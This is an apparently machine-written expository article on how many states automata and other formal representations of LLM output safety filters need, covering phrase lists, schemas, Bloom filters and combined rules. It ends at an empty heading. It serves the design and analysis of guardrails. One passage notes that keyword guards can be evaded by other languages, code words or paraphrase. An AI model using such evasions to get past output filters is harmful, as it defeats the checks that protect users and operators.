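# How large must a formal representation of an output safety policy be?

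## What is a formal representation of an output policy, and how is its size measured?

Companies that deploy large language models usually put filters between the model and the user. These can be lists of banned phrases, classifiers trained on examples of harmful text, or second language models that judge the first model's answers. Each filter is based on an output policy, a decision about which texts the system must not produce. Most such policies exist only as prose for human readers, which a computer cannot apply mechanically. A formal representation is a version of the policy that a computer can apply mechanically, such as an automaton, a logical formula, or a decision diagram. It makes it possible to prove what the filter will do on every possible text. However, some rules that fit in one sentence have formal representations with more parts than any computer could store.

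Mathematically, an output policy is the set of forbidden strings, where a string is any finite sequence of characters. Every other string is permitted. In *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) define a guard as a computable function that takes a prompt and an output and either blocks the output or passes it. A guard is sound if it blocks every forbidden output, permissive if it passes every permitted one, and exact if it does both. Soundness alone is easy to achieve by blocking every output, and permissiveness alone by passing every output.

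A guard is exact if it agrees with the set of forbidden texts as written. For example, if a policy forbids any text with the letters c, a, t in a row, an exact guard must block the word "education". Whether the set matches what its author wanted is a separate and often harder problem.

### Automata and regular expressions

The simplest exact guards are deterministic finite automata, or DFAs. A DFA reads a text once, from left to right. At each moment it is in one of finitely many states, and the current state and the next character together determine the next state. Some states count as forbidden, and the guard blocks any text that leaves the machine in one of them. The DFA for "cat" has four states:

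- State 0, the start: no part of the phrase is in progress. The letter c leads to state 1, anything else back to state 0.
- State 1: the last letter was c. The letter a leads to state 2, another c stays in state 1, anything else leads to state 0.
- State 2: the last two letters were "ca". The letter t leads to state 3, c leads to state 1, anything else leads to state 0.
- State 3: the phrase has occurred. Every character stays here, and the text is forbidden.

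On the input "cacat" the machine goes through states 1, 2, 1, 2, 3. If it went back to state 0 instead of state 1 at the second c, it would miss the phrase. The same method works for any phrase. *Fast Searching in Packed Strings* (2009) describes the resulting machine, called the Knuth-Morris-Pratt automaton, which has m+1 states for a phrase of m characters, one for each prefix of the phrase, including the empty prefix.

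A nondeterministic finite automaton (NFA) can follow several paths at once and accepts a text if any path succeeds. Koo, Liu and He (2024), in *Automata-based constraints for language model decoding*, use the pattern "either a run of a's, or the two letters ab". After reading the first a, an NFA for this pattern is following both alternatives. A DFA can be in only one state at a time, so it needs a state that means "both alternatives are still possible". In general, the equivalent DFA needs a state for each combination of NFA states that can be active together, so an NFA with k states never needs a DFA of more than 2^k states (Gruber and Holzer 2014, *From Finite Automata to Regular Expressions and Back*).

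A regular expression is a written notation for a set of strings. It combines letters by placing one thing after another, choosing between two things, and repeating. The "cat" policy is `.*cat.*`, where `.*` matches any string. Kleene showed in 1956 that regular expressions and finite automata describe exactly the same sets, called the regular languages. Correctly nested brackets are the standard example of a set that is not regular, because a fixed number of states cannot keep count of unlimited depth. Many programming tools have since added features to regular expressions, such as references back to earlier matches, that let them describe sets that are not regular.

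### Tokens and constrained decoding

Language models write in tokens, which are chunks of one or more characters from a fixed vocabulary, and the same text can be split into tokens in different ways. *Machine-Checked Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (Bhat, Dandu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "12", which may be a single token or a "1" followed by a "2". A filter that looked for one token sequence would miss the same phrase split differently. Koo and colleagues solve this by composing the character automaton with a second machine that converts each token into its characters.

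For a DFA, the composition adds transitions but no states. From state 0 of the "cat" machine, the token "ca" leads to state 2 and the token "cat" to state 3. Common vocabularies hold more than 100,000 tokens, and a policy that bans one phrase allows nearly all of them in nearly every state, so a plain table would have about 100,000 entries per state. Koo and colleagues reduce this number with precomputed masks that stand for whole classes of tokens.

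A token automaton makes it possible to constrain a model's output during generation, a method called constrained decoding. At each step, the system looks up which tokens the current state allows, removes the others, lets the model choose from the rest, and updates the state. Unlike an ordinary guard, which checks finished text, constrained decoding has to check whether each prefix can still lead to an acceptable text. In a grammar for sums, for example, the system must remove the token ")" after the prefix "1", because no continuation can supply the missing opening bracket, but can allow it after "(1".

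This is harder to implement correctly than the description suggests. Bhat and colleagues report that earlier work found fast decoders that let ungrammatical outputs through or removed legitimate tokens. They proved, in the proof checker Lean, that their own checker allows a token exactly when some further tokens can complete the output. The proof rests on stated assumptions, including one about whitespace that languages such as Python may not satisfy. Writing the proof exposed a bug in the published algorithm, which could let the output end partway through a word.

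### From text to decision diagrams

Much of what computer scientists know about the size of exact representations concerns decision diagrams, which hardware engineers use to check circuits. A decision diagram computes a yes-or-no answer from a list of bits. Each node tests one bit and has two outgoing edges, one for 0 and one for 1. The edges lead to further tests or to a final answer, and different paths may share nodes. An ordered binary decision diagram (OBDD) tests bits in the same order on every path. For example, a policy on two-bit outputs that forbids only 00 needs two test nodes. The first node tests the first bit and leads to "permitted" if it is 1 and to the second node if it is 0. The second node tests the second bit and leads to "forbidden" if it is 0 and "permitted" if it is 1.

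Suppose every output is exactly n bits long, with the bits numbered X1 to Xn. The policy is then a Boolean function that assigns 1 (forbidden) or 0 (permitted) to each of the 2^n possible outputs. Allowing shorter outputs changes little, since one can pad them with a reserved end marker or use a separate function for each length.

Amarilli, Arenas and colleagues (2024), in *A Circus of Circuits*, spell out how a DFA that reads bits unrolls into a diagram:

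1. For each position i from 1 to n and each state q, make a node that tests bit Xi.
2. If the DFA goes from state q to state r on reading 0, draw the 0-edge of node (i, q) to node (i+1, r). Do the same for 1.
3. After the last bit, put the answer 1 in place of each forbidden state and the answer 0 in place of every other state.

A DFA with s states thus gives a diagram with at most s times n test nodes, which tests the bits in reading order. For a ban on the bit pattern 101 in eight-bit outputs, s is 4 and the bound is 32. Only 26 of those nodes are reachable, partly because the DFA can only be in its start state before the first bit, and deleting the tests whose result no longer matters leaves 18. A DFA that reads characters must first be converted to read bits, which replaces each state with a small tree of tests, at most 255 of them for an eight-bit character.

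The bound is useful mainly for proving that a policy needs a large DFA. If the smallest diagram in reading order has D test nodes, then every DFA for the same policy has at least D/n states. A proof that a Boolean function has only enormous diagrams therefore also gives a policy with only enormous DFAs, and most Boolean functions are of this kind. A small diagram that tests the bits in some other order does not show whether a small left-to-right DFA exists.

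### What fixes the number of states

A DFA may have more states than its policy needs. John Myhill and Anil Nerode found the test for this in the 1950s. Two prefixes need different states exactly when some continuation is forbidden after one and permitted after the other.

If a DFA reaches the same state after the prefixes x and y, it gives the same verdict on xz and yz for every continuation z. If the policy forbids one of these strings and permits the other, the DFA is wrong about one of them. A correct DFA therefore needs different states for prefixes with different forbidden continuations. A machine with one state for each group of prefixes that have the same forbidden continuations is correct, and no correct DFA has fewer states.

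For "cat", prefixes fall into four groups: those that already contain the phrase, those that end in "ca", those that end in "c", and all the rest. The continuation "t" separates the second group from the third. No continuation separates "hello" from "the dog", so they share a state. The same test can show that a machine has more states than it needs. To recognize texts over the letters a and b that end in "ab" or "bb", the standard machine for a list of phrases uses five states, one for each distinct beginning of a phrase, including the empty one. *Minimization of Automata* (2010) uses this example to show that the standard machine need not be the smallest. Three states are enough, because from the second letter on, all that matters is whether the latest letter is a b.

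The same test proves that some machines must be huge. *Lower bounds for the state complexity of probabilistic languages* (Fijalkow, 2019) gives an example in which each text is two bit strings separated by a #, and the policy forbids the text if the strings differ. The continuation "#u" is permitted only after the first string u, so every possible first string needs its own state. For strings of 100 bits, that is 2^100 states, more than 10^30, even though the policy can be stated in one line. An NFA needs only a number of states proportional to the length of the strings, because it can follow a separate path for each position at which they might differ.

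Counting groups also shows how a length limit affects the number of states needed. If one DFA handles the policy at every length, a limit makes no difference. If none does, then for infinitely many limits n, a DFA that is correct up to length n needs at least (n+3)/2 states, a bound by Karp that Ganardi, Hucke and colleagues cite in *Automata theory on sliding windows* (2017). Checking nested brackets takes close to this minimum, with about n/2 states to record the depth. Checking that a text contains equally many a's, b's and c's takes at most (2n+1)^2 states in Fijalkow's construction. Hartmanis and Shank proved in 1968 that recognising prime numbers written in binary takes exponentially many states. No policy needs more than one state for each possible text up to the limit, plus at most one for anything longer.

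### Four measures of size

"Size" has so far meant the number of states. It can also mean the working memory a check needs, the time a check takes, or the length of the written rules. A policy can be very large by one of these measures and very small by another.

Working memory is the measure most easily confused with the number of states. A running DFA has to store only its current state, and numbering s states takes about log2(s) bits. Ganardi and colleagues treat a DFA this way, as an algorithm that reads a stream of characters and whose memory holds the encoded state. A program can check the policy on two equal strings with little more than 100 bits of memory by storing the first string and comparing the second with it. A table with a row for each of the 2^100 states would be impossible to build, but checking one text doesn't require it. An engineer would need the table to work out the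 allowed tokens for every state in advance, or to compare two policies by comparing their machines state by state. A short program may therefore decide a policy even when its explicit representation has exponentially many states.

The length of the written rules can understate or overstate the size of the automaton needed to represent them. A regular expression with n letters always has an NFA of n+1 states. Gruber and Holzer report that it never needs a DFA of more than 2^n + 1 states, and that for infinitely many n, some expression over a two-letter alphabet needs at least 5/4 times 2^(n/2). That lower bound passes a billion states at around 60 letters, which is less than one line of text. In contrast, Koo and colleagues point out that requiring an output to be a piece of some reference text u takes a regular expression that grows with the square of the length of u, while the automaton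 grows only in proportion to that length.

Time per check depends more on the kind of machine than on its number of states. A DFA does one table lookup per character, however many states it has. A program that runs an NFA directly uses less space but takes longer, because it has to update every active path at each character. In constrained decoding, the checker must also determine which tokens in the whole vocabulary are allowed at every step. Bhat and colleagues estimate that testing each token from scratch takes seconds, while a usable system has only milliseconds. This delay motivates compilation, which translates the rules before use into a form that makes each check fast. Compilation reduces the time per check but increases the number of states, which can grow exponentially.

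### When an exact guard exists at all

Amer and colleagues show that, for a generator that can produce every finite string, an exact guard exists if and only if the policy is decidable. A policy is decidable if some algorithm always halts and correctly determines whether a given string is forbidden.

If the policy is decidable, the algorithm that decides it is an exact guard. Conversely, an exact guard lets us decide whether any string w is forbidden. We search through all prompts and all random choices of the generator until one combination produces w. The search ends because the generator can produce every string. We then give the guard that prompt and w, and its verdict is the answer. If the policy is undecidable, every guard errs on infinitely many strings, because a list of exceptions could correct finitely many errors and make the guard exact. A guard that blocks every forbidden output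 must then also block infinitely many permitted ones.

The paper stresses that this result has fewer practical implications than it may seem to. The theorem is about the number of strings and sets no minimum for the average error. For any probability distribution over outputs, a sound guard can block permitted outputs as rarely as desired by passing the permitted outputs on a large enough finite list and blocking everything else.

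The paper then classifies particular policies as decidable or undecidable. A ban on certain phrasings is decidable whenever they form a regular language, which allows for some context, such as a ban on one word unless a certain other word comes right after it. A policy that forbids every false sentence of arithmetic and no true one is undecidable, by Gödel's incompleteness theorem, although an algorithm exists for arithmetic with addition alone. Policies on what a program does when it runs are undecidable too. The proof takes an arbitrary computation and builds a program that first carries it out silently and then does something harmful. An algorithm that could decide whether this program is harmful could also decide whether the computation ever ends, and Turing proved that no algorithm can do that in general. If all the programs stop within a number of steps that can be calculated from their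 text, such a policy becomes decidable, because the guard can run them. A similar undecidability result covers messages to a recipient who carries out encoded instructions perfectly and without limits of time or memory. Few people fit that description, and Amer and colleagues state that their result is not a theorem about persuasion.

Watching actions is much easier than judging program text. Suppose a monitor sees each action of a running program before it happens and can stop it, and the policy specifies a fixed set of harmful actions. Then a monitor that stops the program just before any action in the set enforces the policy exactly, and as a DFA over actions it has only two states. This advantage is lost when the harmful action is delivering a text, because the monitor must then judge the text, which is the guard's problem.

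Real systems limit the length of their outputs, so the set of forbidden outputs is finite. Every finite set is decidable, so an exact guard always exists, even for the arithmetic and program policies. But for an undecidable policy, no algorithm can take any length limit as input and produce the correct guard. The theorem also doesn't show how large the guard must be. In the worst case it is a list of verdicts, and there are about 10^2408 different outputs of 1,000 bytes. A smaller representation usually exists, such as the four states for "cat", but it is not guaranteed. Amer and colleagues cite a 2026 result by Ball and colleagues that, under cryptographic assumptions, there may be no efficient filter even where an exact one exists.

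## Which output policies need only a small machine?

A policy needs few states when only a few facts about the text so far can affect the verdict. Many rules that companies write down are like this, including lists of banned phrases, formats such as card numbers, and templates for structured data. For most of them, a simple formula gives the number of states before anyone builds the machine.

### Lists of phrases

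The four-state machine for "cat" extends to any number of phrases. Aho and Corasick (1975), in *Efficient String Matching*, worked out the method for a program that searched a library's citation index. Their example is the list "he", "she", "his", "hers":

1. Create state 0, which stands for the empty text.
2. Spell out each keyword as a path from state 0, and reuse states that already exist. "He" adds two states and "she" adds three. "His" adds only two, because a state for "h" exists already, and "hers" adds two after "he". The total is ten.
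3. Give every state except state 0 a failure link. It leads to the state for the longest proper ending of the current text that is also the beginning of a keyword. The link from "she", for example, leads to "he".
4. Mark the states at which a keyword ends. The state "she" counts for both "she" and "he".

The machine follows the paths while the next character matches. When it doesn't, the machine takes the failure link and tries the same character again. On the word "ushers", it stays in state 0 for the u, then follows the path for "she" and finds the keywords "she" and "he". No path for r leads out of "she", so the machine takes the failure link to "he", continues to "her", and finds "hers" at the final s. The machine makes fewer than 2n moves on a text of n characters, however many keywords the list has.

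Each state stands for a different beginning of a keyword, so the number of states is at most the total length of the keywords plus one. *Succinct Dictionary Matching With No Slowdown* (2010) gives this bound. Here the bound is 13, and the machine has 10 states. de Queiroz (2026) proved in the proof checker Isabelle that the search reports exactly the keywords that end at each position. The proof covers a reference version of the algorithm, not the faster libraries that most programs use.

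A guard can often be smaller than a search program because it only has to detect whether any keyword has occurred. Every text that contains "she" or "hers" also contains "he", so the first two keywords are redundant. The remaining policy needs four states: nothing in progress, "h", "hi", and forbidden.

Aho and Corasick also point out that such machines can run in sequence. For example, a policy might forbid any text that mentions an item from one list and later an item from a second list. The guard runs the first machine until it finds a match, then switches to the second, so the machines' sizes add rather than multiply.

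### A standard that sets a minimum size

A Chinese national standard specifies how long a keyword list should be. The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), numbered GB/T 45654-2025, has applied to public generative AI services since November 2025. Its reference methods for safety assessment call for a library of at least 10,000 keywords, updated at least once a week. The library must cover 17 risks, with at least 200 keywords for each of eight risks, such as inciting subversion or promoting violence, and at least 100 for each of nine kinds of discrimination. These minimums add up to 2,500, so providers can choose how to distribute the other 7,500. For models that run on a user's own device, the standard requires providers to review outputs with keyword libraries or similar technology.

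The standard gives no length for the keywords, but we can estimate the machine's size by assuming each keyword has four Chinese characters. In the UTF-8 encoding, a Chinese character usually takes three bytes, so 10,000 keywords take 120,000 bytes and the machine has at most 120,001 states. A full table has 256 entries per state, one for each possible byte, so at four bytes per entry it takes about 120 MB.

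With failure links, the machine stores only the paths and one link per state instead of the full table. Kanda, Akabe and Oda (2022), in *Engineering faster double-array Aho-Corasick automata*, tested a layout that uses 16 bytes per state, which would reduce the 120 MB to about 2 MB. Machines for real lists are smaller still because words share beginnings. The 10,000 most frequent Japanese words in their data average 6.7 bytes, which gives an upper bound of about 67,000 states, but the machine had 27,900 and used 440 KiB. It scanned a million sentences in about 0.6 seconds on one processor core. Building its main arrays took less than two milliseconds, so weekly updates are practical. A list of a million Japanese words needed 4.9 million states and about 75 MiB.

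Under the same reference methods, classification models should cover all 31 risks in the standard, not just the 17 that the keyword library covers. The other 14 include copyright infringement, defamation, invasion of privacy, and answers that are inaccurate or useless. The keyword library probably omits these risks because they have no typical vocabulary. For example, whether a sentence defames someone depends on facts about that person, which a keyword match can't check.

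### Formats, distances and counts

A fixed format is like a phrase in which some positions accept a whole class of characters. For example, a US Social Security number has the form 123-45-6789. The format treats the digits 0 to 9 alike, so the machine can classify every character as a digit, a hyphen, or something else. The format is then a single phrase of 11 symbols, and a machine that detects it needs 12 states.

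The same idea handles many disguised spellings. If each letter of a 12-letter word has three look-alike characters, the word has 4^12 spellings, or almost 17 million. The machine still needs only 13 states, as long as no character stands for two different letters.

Payment card numbers also include a checksum. For a 16-digit number, the check doubles every second digit starting with the first, subtracts 9 from any result above 9, and adds everything up. The number is valid if the total is divisible by 10. To enforce a policy that forbids valid numbers with no digit directly before or after them, the machine has to track how many digits it has read and the last digit of the running total. That takes 150 states for the first 15 digits and four more for the remaining cases.

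If the policy forbids a valid card number anywhere, even inside a longer run of digits, a new candidate starts at every digit, and the machine must keep a running total for each. For any two different strings of 15 digits, some continuation completes a valid number after one string but not after the other. By the Myhill-Nerode test, the machine needs at least 10^15 states. A small change in the rule's wording therefore makes the difference between a machine that fits in a few kilobytes and one that can't be built.

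Some rules forbid one thing too close to another, for example symbol A followed within n symbols by symbol B. The machine sets a countdown to n at each A. It doesn't need to store earlier A's, because the latest A always has the latest deadline. This takes n+2 states: n for the countdown, one for "no recent A", and one for "forbidden". If A and B are phrases, the machine must also track how much of each phrase has appeared. This multiplies the n+1 permitted states by at most the number of states needed to track the phrases.

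A limit on the number of flagged words also needs only a small machine. If a text may contain at most t flagged words, a machine that reads whole words needs t+2 states, one for each count from 0 to t and one for "forbidden". Filters for training data use rules of this kind. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, flagged any document with two or more terms from a list of 6,178 biology terms, which corresponds to t = 1. The pipeline in *FLUX* (2026) rejects a web address if it contains two matches from a list of mildly suspicious substrings or one match from a stricter list.

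A policy that limits the total number of flagged words in an output, counting repetitions, needs only a small machine. If the policy instead limits the number of different flagged words, the machine has to record which ones have already occurred. With a list of 6,178 flagged words and a limit of five, the first policy needs 7 states and the second about 7.5 × 10^16. With a limit of one, the second policy needs 6,180 states, which is still manageable.

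### Schemas for function calls

Language models operate other software by writing function calls, such as a request to a weather service with a location and a unit of temperature. A schema specifies the permitted form of a call: the function's name, the field names, and the type of value in each field. The machines for consecutive parts run in sequence, so their sizes add. A choice between fixed values, such as "celsius" and "fahrenheit", is a short phrase list. The machine's size is therefore roughly proportional to the schema's, provided that the schema has no recursion (no part can contain another copy of itself) and doesn't leave too many options open. If fields can appear in any order, for example, the machine has to track which ones have appeared, and 20 fields have more than a million combinations.

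In *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata*, Dang and Ermon (2026) measured the machines they used to constrain diffusion language models on several thousand function-calling tasks. These models fill in many positions of a text at once instead of writing from left to right. The tasks came from the xLAM dataset and from the live and non-live parts of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), and each task appeared in both JSON and Python syntax.

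| Tasks and format | Machines | Median states | 95th percentile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xLAM, JSON | 1,000 | 154 | 387 | 1,400 |
| xLAM, Python | 1,000 | 102 | 287 | 1,227 |
| BFCL non-live, JSON | 1,000 | 122 | 357 | 818 |
| BFCL non-live, Python | 1,000 | 90 | 272 | 713 |
| BFCL live, JSON | 1,351 | 385 | 997 | 2,459 |
| BFCL live, Python | 1,351 | 301 | 778 | 1,613 |

All of these are DFAs, and none has more than 2,459 states. The largest machine in each row is 5 to 12 times the size of the median one, so an average would be a poor estimate of the size for a typical schema. The exception among the tasks was SQL database queries, which required NFAs because the equivalent DFAs would have been exponentially large.

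The machines also add little time to generation. On 200 BFCL examples, the fastest version of the method took 4% longer than generation without constraints, and accuracy rose from 67.5% to about 79%. Much of the gain came from preventing errors of form, such as writing prose instead of a function call or misspelling a field name.

### Lists of arbitrary items

A company may want to block any output that contains an item from a list, such as passages from protected books or records from a private database. By the phrase-list formula, a list of a billion 16-byte records needs at most 16 billion plus one states. Records with the same beginning can share states, which reduces the total, but if the records have no pattern in common, no representation can be short.

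Different lists need different guards, and b bits of memory can distinguish at most 2^b of them. If a list holds a billion records drawn at random from all 16-byte strings, an exact guard almost always needs about 100 bits per record, or 12.4 GB in total, because there are so many possible lists. This minimum applies to automata, logical formulas, ordinary programs and neural networks.

A guard can be smaller if it must block all N listed items but may also wrongly block a fraction e of all other items, its false-positive rate. With any given memory contents, it blocks roughly a fraction e of all possible items, so the chance that it blocks all of N randomly chosen items is about e^N. To cover every possible list of N items, the guard therefore needs about (1/e)^N different memory contents, and distinguishing that many takes about N log2(1/e) bits.

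A Bloom filter, which Burton Bloom proposed in 1970, comes close to this minimum. It starts as an array of zeros. For each listed item, k hash functions compute k positions in the array, and the filter sets the bits there to 1. To check an item, the filter computes its k positions and blocks the item if all of those bits are 1. It never misses a listed item, but it blocks an unlisted one if its k bits were all set for other items. With the best choice of k, about half the bits are 1, so this happens with probability 2^-k. The array then has k/ln 2 bits per item, which is 1.44 times the minimum.

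For a billion items and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the minimum is about 10 bits per item, or 1.25 GB. A Bloom filter with ten hash functions takes about 1.8 GB. The rule takes one sentence to state, but the filter is far larger than any of the keyword machines above. It still fits easily in a server's memory.

A false-positive rate of 0.1% applies to each check, and one output needs many checks. If the protected passages are ten words long, an output of 1,000 words has 991 places where one could begin. If the errors are independent, the filter would wrongly block about 63% of harmless outputs of that length. To wrongly block only one in a thousand, the rate per check has to be about one in a million, which raises the minimum to 2.5 GB and the Bloom filter to 3.6 GB. Alternatively, the guard can look up every hit in the full list, which makes it exact again but requires it to store the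 list.

### Exact machines that miss the purpose

A guard that enforces a rule exactly will still make mistakes if the rule is flawed. Aho and Corasick ran into a mild form of this problem when a search for "ion" also found "motion", so their program let users require a space or punctuation mark before or after a keyword. This requirement also keeps "cat" from matching "education", and it adds only a few states.

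Matching whole words doesn't prevent false alarms when the word itself has a harmless use. A list that contains "kill" would flag every use of the word, including one in a question about ending a computer process, an example from *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026). The XSTest test set (Röttger et al., 2024) contains harmless prompts with such words. Even the learned guardrail in the 2026 paper wrongly flagged 4.8% of XSTest's harmless prompts.

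A word list can also be reused for a purpose it wasn't written for. The web-text dataset C4 excluded every document that contained any word from a list of "bad" words. According to *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021), the list was originally meant to keep such words out of a search engine's autocompletions. It includes the word "sex". Leaving that word out of autocompletions does little harm, but dropping every page that contains it also removes medical articles.

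O'Brien and colleagues measured the errors of a keyword filter designed to remove text about dangerous biology from training data. A language model, Llama 3.3 70B, extracted candidate terms from 15,231 relevant papers, and the researchers kept 6,178 terms. They then tested the list on other papers from the same collection and on versions of papers rewritten as lectures, exams and articles. The list caught 98% of the documents on the target topic, but only 58% of the documents it flagged were on that topic. Given the size of the test set, this means the list flagged about 53% of the harmless documents.

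That was a hard test, because most of the harmless documents were also about biology. On ordinary training data, the list flagged a much smaller share of documents, 8.4%, but most of those flags seem to have been false alarms too. Of the roughly 75,000 flagged web documents that Llama classified, it labeled only about 11% as on the target topic. This is not very surprising, because the list contains general terms such as "bioinformatics" and "inactivated vaccine".

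Precision, the share of flagged documents that were on topic, fell from 58% to 44% in a second test that included some of these web documents. The list had already flagged every document that the researchers added from the web, so the drop is weak evidence of how the list performs on a random sample of text.

O'Brien and colleagues chose to remove too much training data rather than too little, and saw no loss in the model's unrelated abilities. That choice is reasonable because losing a training document does little harm. But when a guard on outputs raises a false alarm, a user doesn't get an answer.

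The 98% figure is probably too optimistic for a guard as well, because the target documents came from the same collection as the keywords and their writers had no reason to avoid the listed terms. Someone trying to get a forbidden answer past a guard can ask for it in another language, in code words, or as a description that never names the substance. Extra entries can cover anticipated variants, but a paraphrase may share no words with the original.

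The filter in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) shows a similar trade-off. The researchers aimed for a list of terms that would remove text about misbehaving AI, catching all 230 of their labelled examples while removing less than 10% of the training data. The resulting list mostly caught writing on science, software, biology and military or government topics, and "machine learning" and "neural networks" were among its most frequent triggers. Since they designed the list around those 230 examples, catching them all doesn't show how many new examples it would miss.

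Schemas have the same limitation. In one of Dang and Ermon's examples, a user asks to set an air conditioner to cool mode and doesn't mention the fan. The model sets the fan to high, but the reference answer is medium. Both values fit the schema, so the machine accepts both. Dang and Ermon also warn that the method could produce well-formed but malicious function calls.

Their Sudoku task, which uses four-by-four grids, measures this gap. A DFA with 21 states guarantees that the output has the right format and keeps the digits already given. It does not check whether a digit repeats in a row, column or box, because that would take an exponentially larger DFA. With the constraint, every output had the right format, and the better of the two models solved 92.4% of the puzzles when it always chose the most probable tokens. Its answers to the other 7.6% had wrong digits.

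For rules about meaning or effect, Amer and colleagues recommend that policymakers specify a tolerated error rate and the kinds of use and adversary it applies to. The Chinese standard already does part of this. In its tests, at least 90% of a model's sampled outputs must be free of all 31 risks. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer.

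## Why do several small rules combine into one very large machine?

Most policies contain many rules, and a single DFA that enforces them all has to track every rule at once. For phrase lists, the sizes of the individual machines add, so the combined machine stays fairly small. For many other rules the sizes multiply, so twenty rules that need four states each can require a machine with billions of states.

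### The product construction

The standard way to combine two DFAs is the product construction. It builds a machine whose states are pairs, one state from each original machine:

1. Start with the pair of the two start states.
2. For each pair and each character, look up where the two machines go, and draw a transition to that new pair. Add the pair if it doesn't exist yet.
3. Repeat until no new pairs appear.
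4. Mark a pair as forbidden if either of its states is forbidden.

Combining a machine that has s states with one that has t states gives at most s times t pairs of states, and combining k machines with s states each gives at most s^k combinations. If a forbidden text stays forbidden whatever follows, all the forbidden combinations can merge into one state.

For example, one rule bans "cat" and another bans more than five exclamation marks. The first machine has three permitted states and the second has six. Any progress through "cat" can occur with any count of exclamation marks, so the combined machine needs 3 × 6 + 1 = 19 states, including one for banned text. Bans on "cat" and "dog" combine into only six states, because a text that ends in "c" or "ca" can't also end in "d" or "do", which rules out four of the nine pairs of permitted states.

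*Deflating the Big Bang* (Smith, Estan and colleagues, 2008) proves a theorem about this difference. It calls a state unambiguous if some string leads to it and every text that leads to it ends in that string. If two machines have only unambiguous states and meet two further technical conditions, their combination has fewer states than the two machines have in total. Detectors for plain phrases qualify, provided they keep reading after they report a match. A detector for "retr, and later passwd" does not, because its state must record that "retr" has occurred, however much text has followed. When it is combined with another machine, the result must track the other machine's progress in two sets of states, one for texts with "retr" and one for texts without.

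### Pairs of words

Suppose a hospital uses a language model to write messages to staff. A message may contain a patient's name or a diagnosis, but not both a patient's name and that patient's diagnosis. With m patients, the policy has m word pairs, and it forbids any text that contains both words of at least one pair, in either order. To keep the count simple, assume each word is a single symbol and belongs to only one pair.

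A detector for one pair has four states: neither word so far, only the name, only the diagnosis, and both, which is forbidden. In the product of m detectors, all combinations that include a completed pair merge into one forbidden state. In the remaining combinations, each detector is in one of its three allowed states, which gives 3^m allowed states and 3^m + 1 in total.

No other construction can use fewer states. Take two permitted prefixes that contain different sets of listed words. Some word c occurs in only one of them. Append c's partner to both. The text with c now contains a complete pair and is forbidden, while the text without c has no complete pair and is still permitted. By the Myhill-Nerode test, the two prefixes need different states. There are 3^m possible sets of listed words in a permitted text, so permitted texts need 3^m states, and forbidden texts need one more.

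For 10 pairs, the machine requires 59,050 states, and its table takes about 5 MB at four bytes per entry. For 20 pairs, it requires about 3.5 billion states, and the table takes about 570 GB. If the words are spelled out in letters, the machine requires even more states.

Twenty separate detectors enforce the same policy with 40 bits of memory, two for each pair of words. Each bit records whether one word has occurred, and a detector blocks the text when both of its bits are set. The single DFA needs 32 bits to store its current state, so it saves 8 bits of working memory but needs a 570 GB table.

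Small changes to the policy can greatly change the number of states. If the policy forbids a diagnosis only when it comes after the patient's name, each pair has two permitted states instead of three, and 20 pairs need 2^20 + 1 states, or about a million. If the policy forbids any listed name together with any listed diagnosis, four states are enough for any number of patients, but the policy also blocks a message that mentions one patient's name and another's diagnosis.

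### Exact and bounded distances

A single rule can also require exponentially many states. As the previous section showed, a ban on B within n symbols after A needs n+2 states. If the rule instead forbids B exactly n symbols after A, the machine's state must record which of the last n symbols were A's. There are 2^n possibilities, and the machine must distinguish them all. If two prefixes differ at one of these positions, we can append neutral symbols until that position is exactly n symbols before the next one, then write B. One text is then forbidden and the other permitted. For n = 20, the bounded rule takes 22 states and the exact rule takes 1,048,577.

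The machine only has to track the latest A under the bounded rule, but it has to track every A under the exact rule, because an earlier A can lead to a violation where a later one doesn't.

A machine can sometimes be much smaller if it tracks only the first occurrence of a pattern. *Fast and Memory-Efficient Regular Expression Matching for Deep Packet Inspection* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2006) studies a rule from Snort, a program that scans network traffic for attacks. The rule matches "AUTH" followed by a white-space character and then 100 characters without a line break, which may be an attempt to overflow a server's memory. Compiled directly, the rule takes more than 10,000 states, because the machine tracks every "AUTH" to report all overlapping matches. Yu and colleagues rewrote it to track only the first "AUTH", which takes 106 states. This is safe because a line break that stops the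 first match also stops every later match already in progress. The change doesn't affect the decisions of a guard that only has to decide whether to block a text.

### NFAs, complements and intersections

The two policies above that need large DFAs have small NFAs. For the word pairs, the NFA guesses which pair the text will complete and tracks only that pair, which takes 2m + 2 states, or 42 for 20 pairs. For the exact distance, the NFA guesses which A will matter and counts from there, which takes n + 2 states.

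The subset construction, the standard method for converting an NFA into a DFA, begins at the NFA's start state and follows every character to find all the sets of states that can be active together. Each set becomes one DFA state. In the word-pair NFA, the set of active states shows exactly which listed words have occurred, so the construction finds the same 3^m permitted combinations.

The complement of a set of texts contains all the other texts. With a DFA, taking the complement adds no states, because it only requires swapping the verdicts "forbidden" and "permitted". With an NFA, swapping doesn't work, since the same text can have one path that accepts and another that rejects. The usual solution is to convert the NFA into a DFA first, which can take exponentially many states.

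The word pairs show that this growth can be unavoidable. For m pairs, an NFA that accepts exactly the permitted texts needs at least 2^m states, which is more than a million for 20 pairs. Choosing one word from each pair and writing the chosen words in a fixed order gives 2^m different texts, each of which is still permitted when written twice in a row. If the NFA accepted two of these doubled texts by paths that were in the same state halfway through, it could also follow the first half of one path and the second half of the other, and so accept a forbidden text that contains both words of some pair. The NFA therefore needs a different halfway state for each of the 2^m doubled texts.

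This matters when the policy's author describes what is permitted, as in a schema. For one pair, a short regular expression describes the permitted texts, which are those that lack the name, the diagnosis or both. The whole policy is the intersection of m such expressions. Ordinary regular expressions have no intersection operator, but some tools add one. In the worst case, an expression with intersections needs an NFA of exponential size, and the equivalent DFA can be doubly exponential, about 2^(2^n).

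Adding a complement operator can make the machine grow even more. Each complement may require a conversion to a DFA, which can increase the size exponentially. Joining the result to another expression can make it nondeterministic again, so the next complement can cause another exponential increase. Larry Stockmeyer and Albert Meyer showed in the 1970s that no fixed number of stacked exponentials bounds this growth.

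### Rules about time

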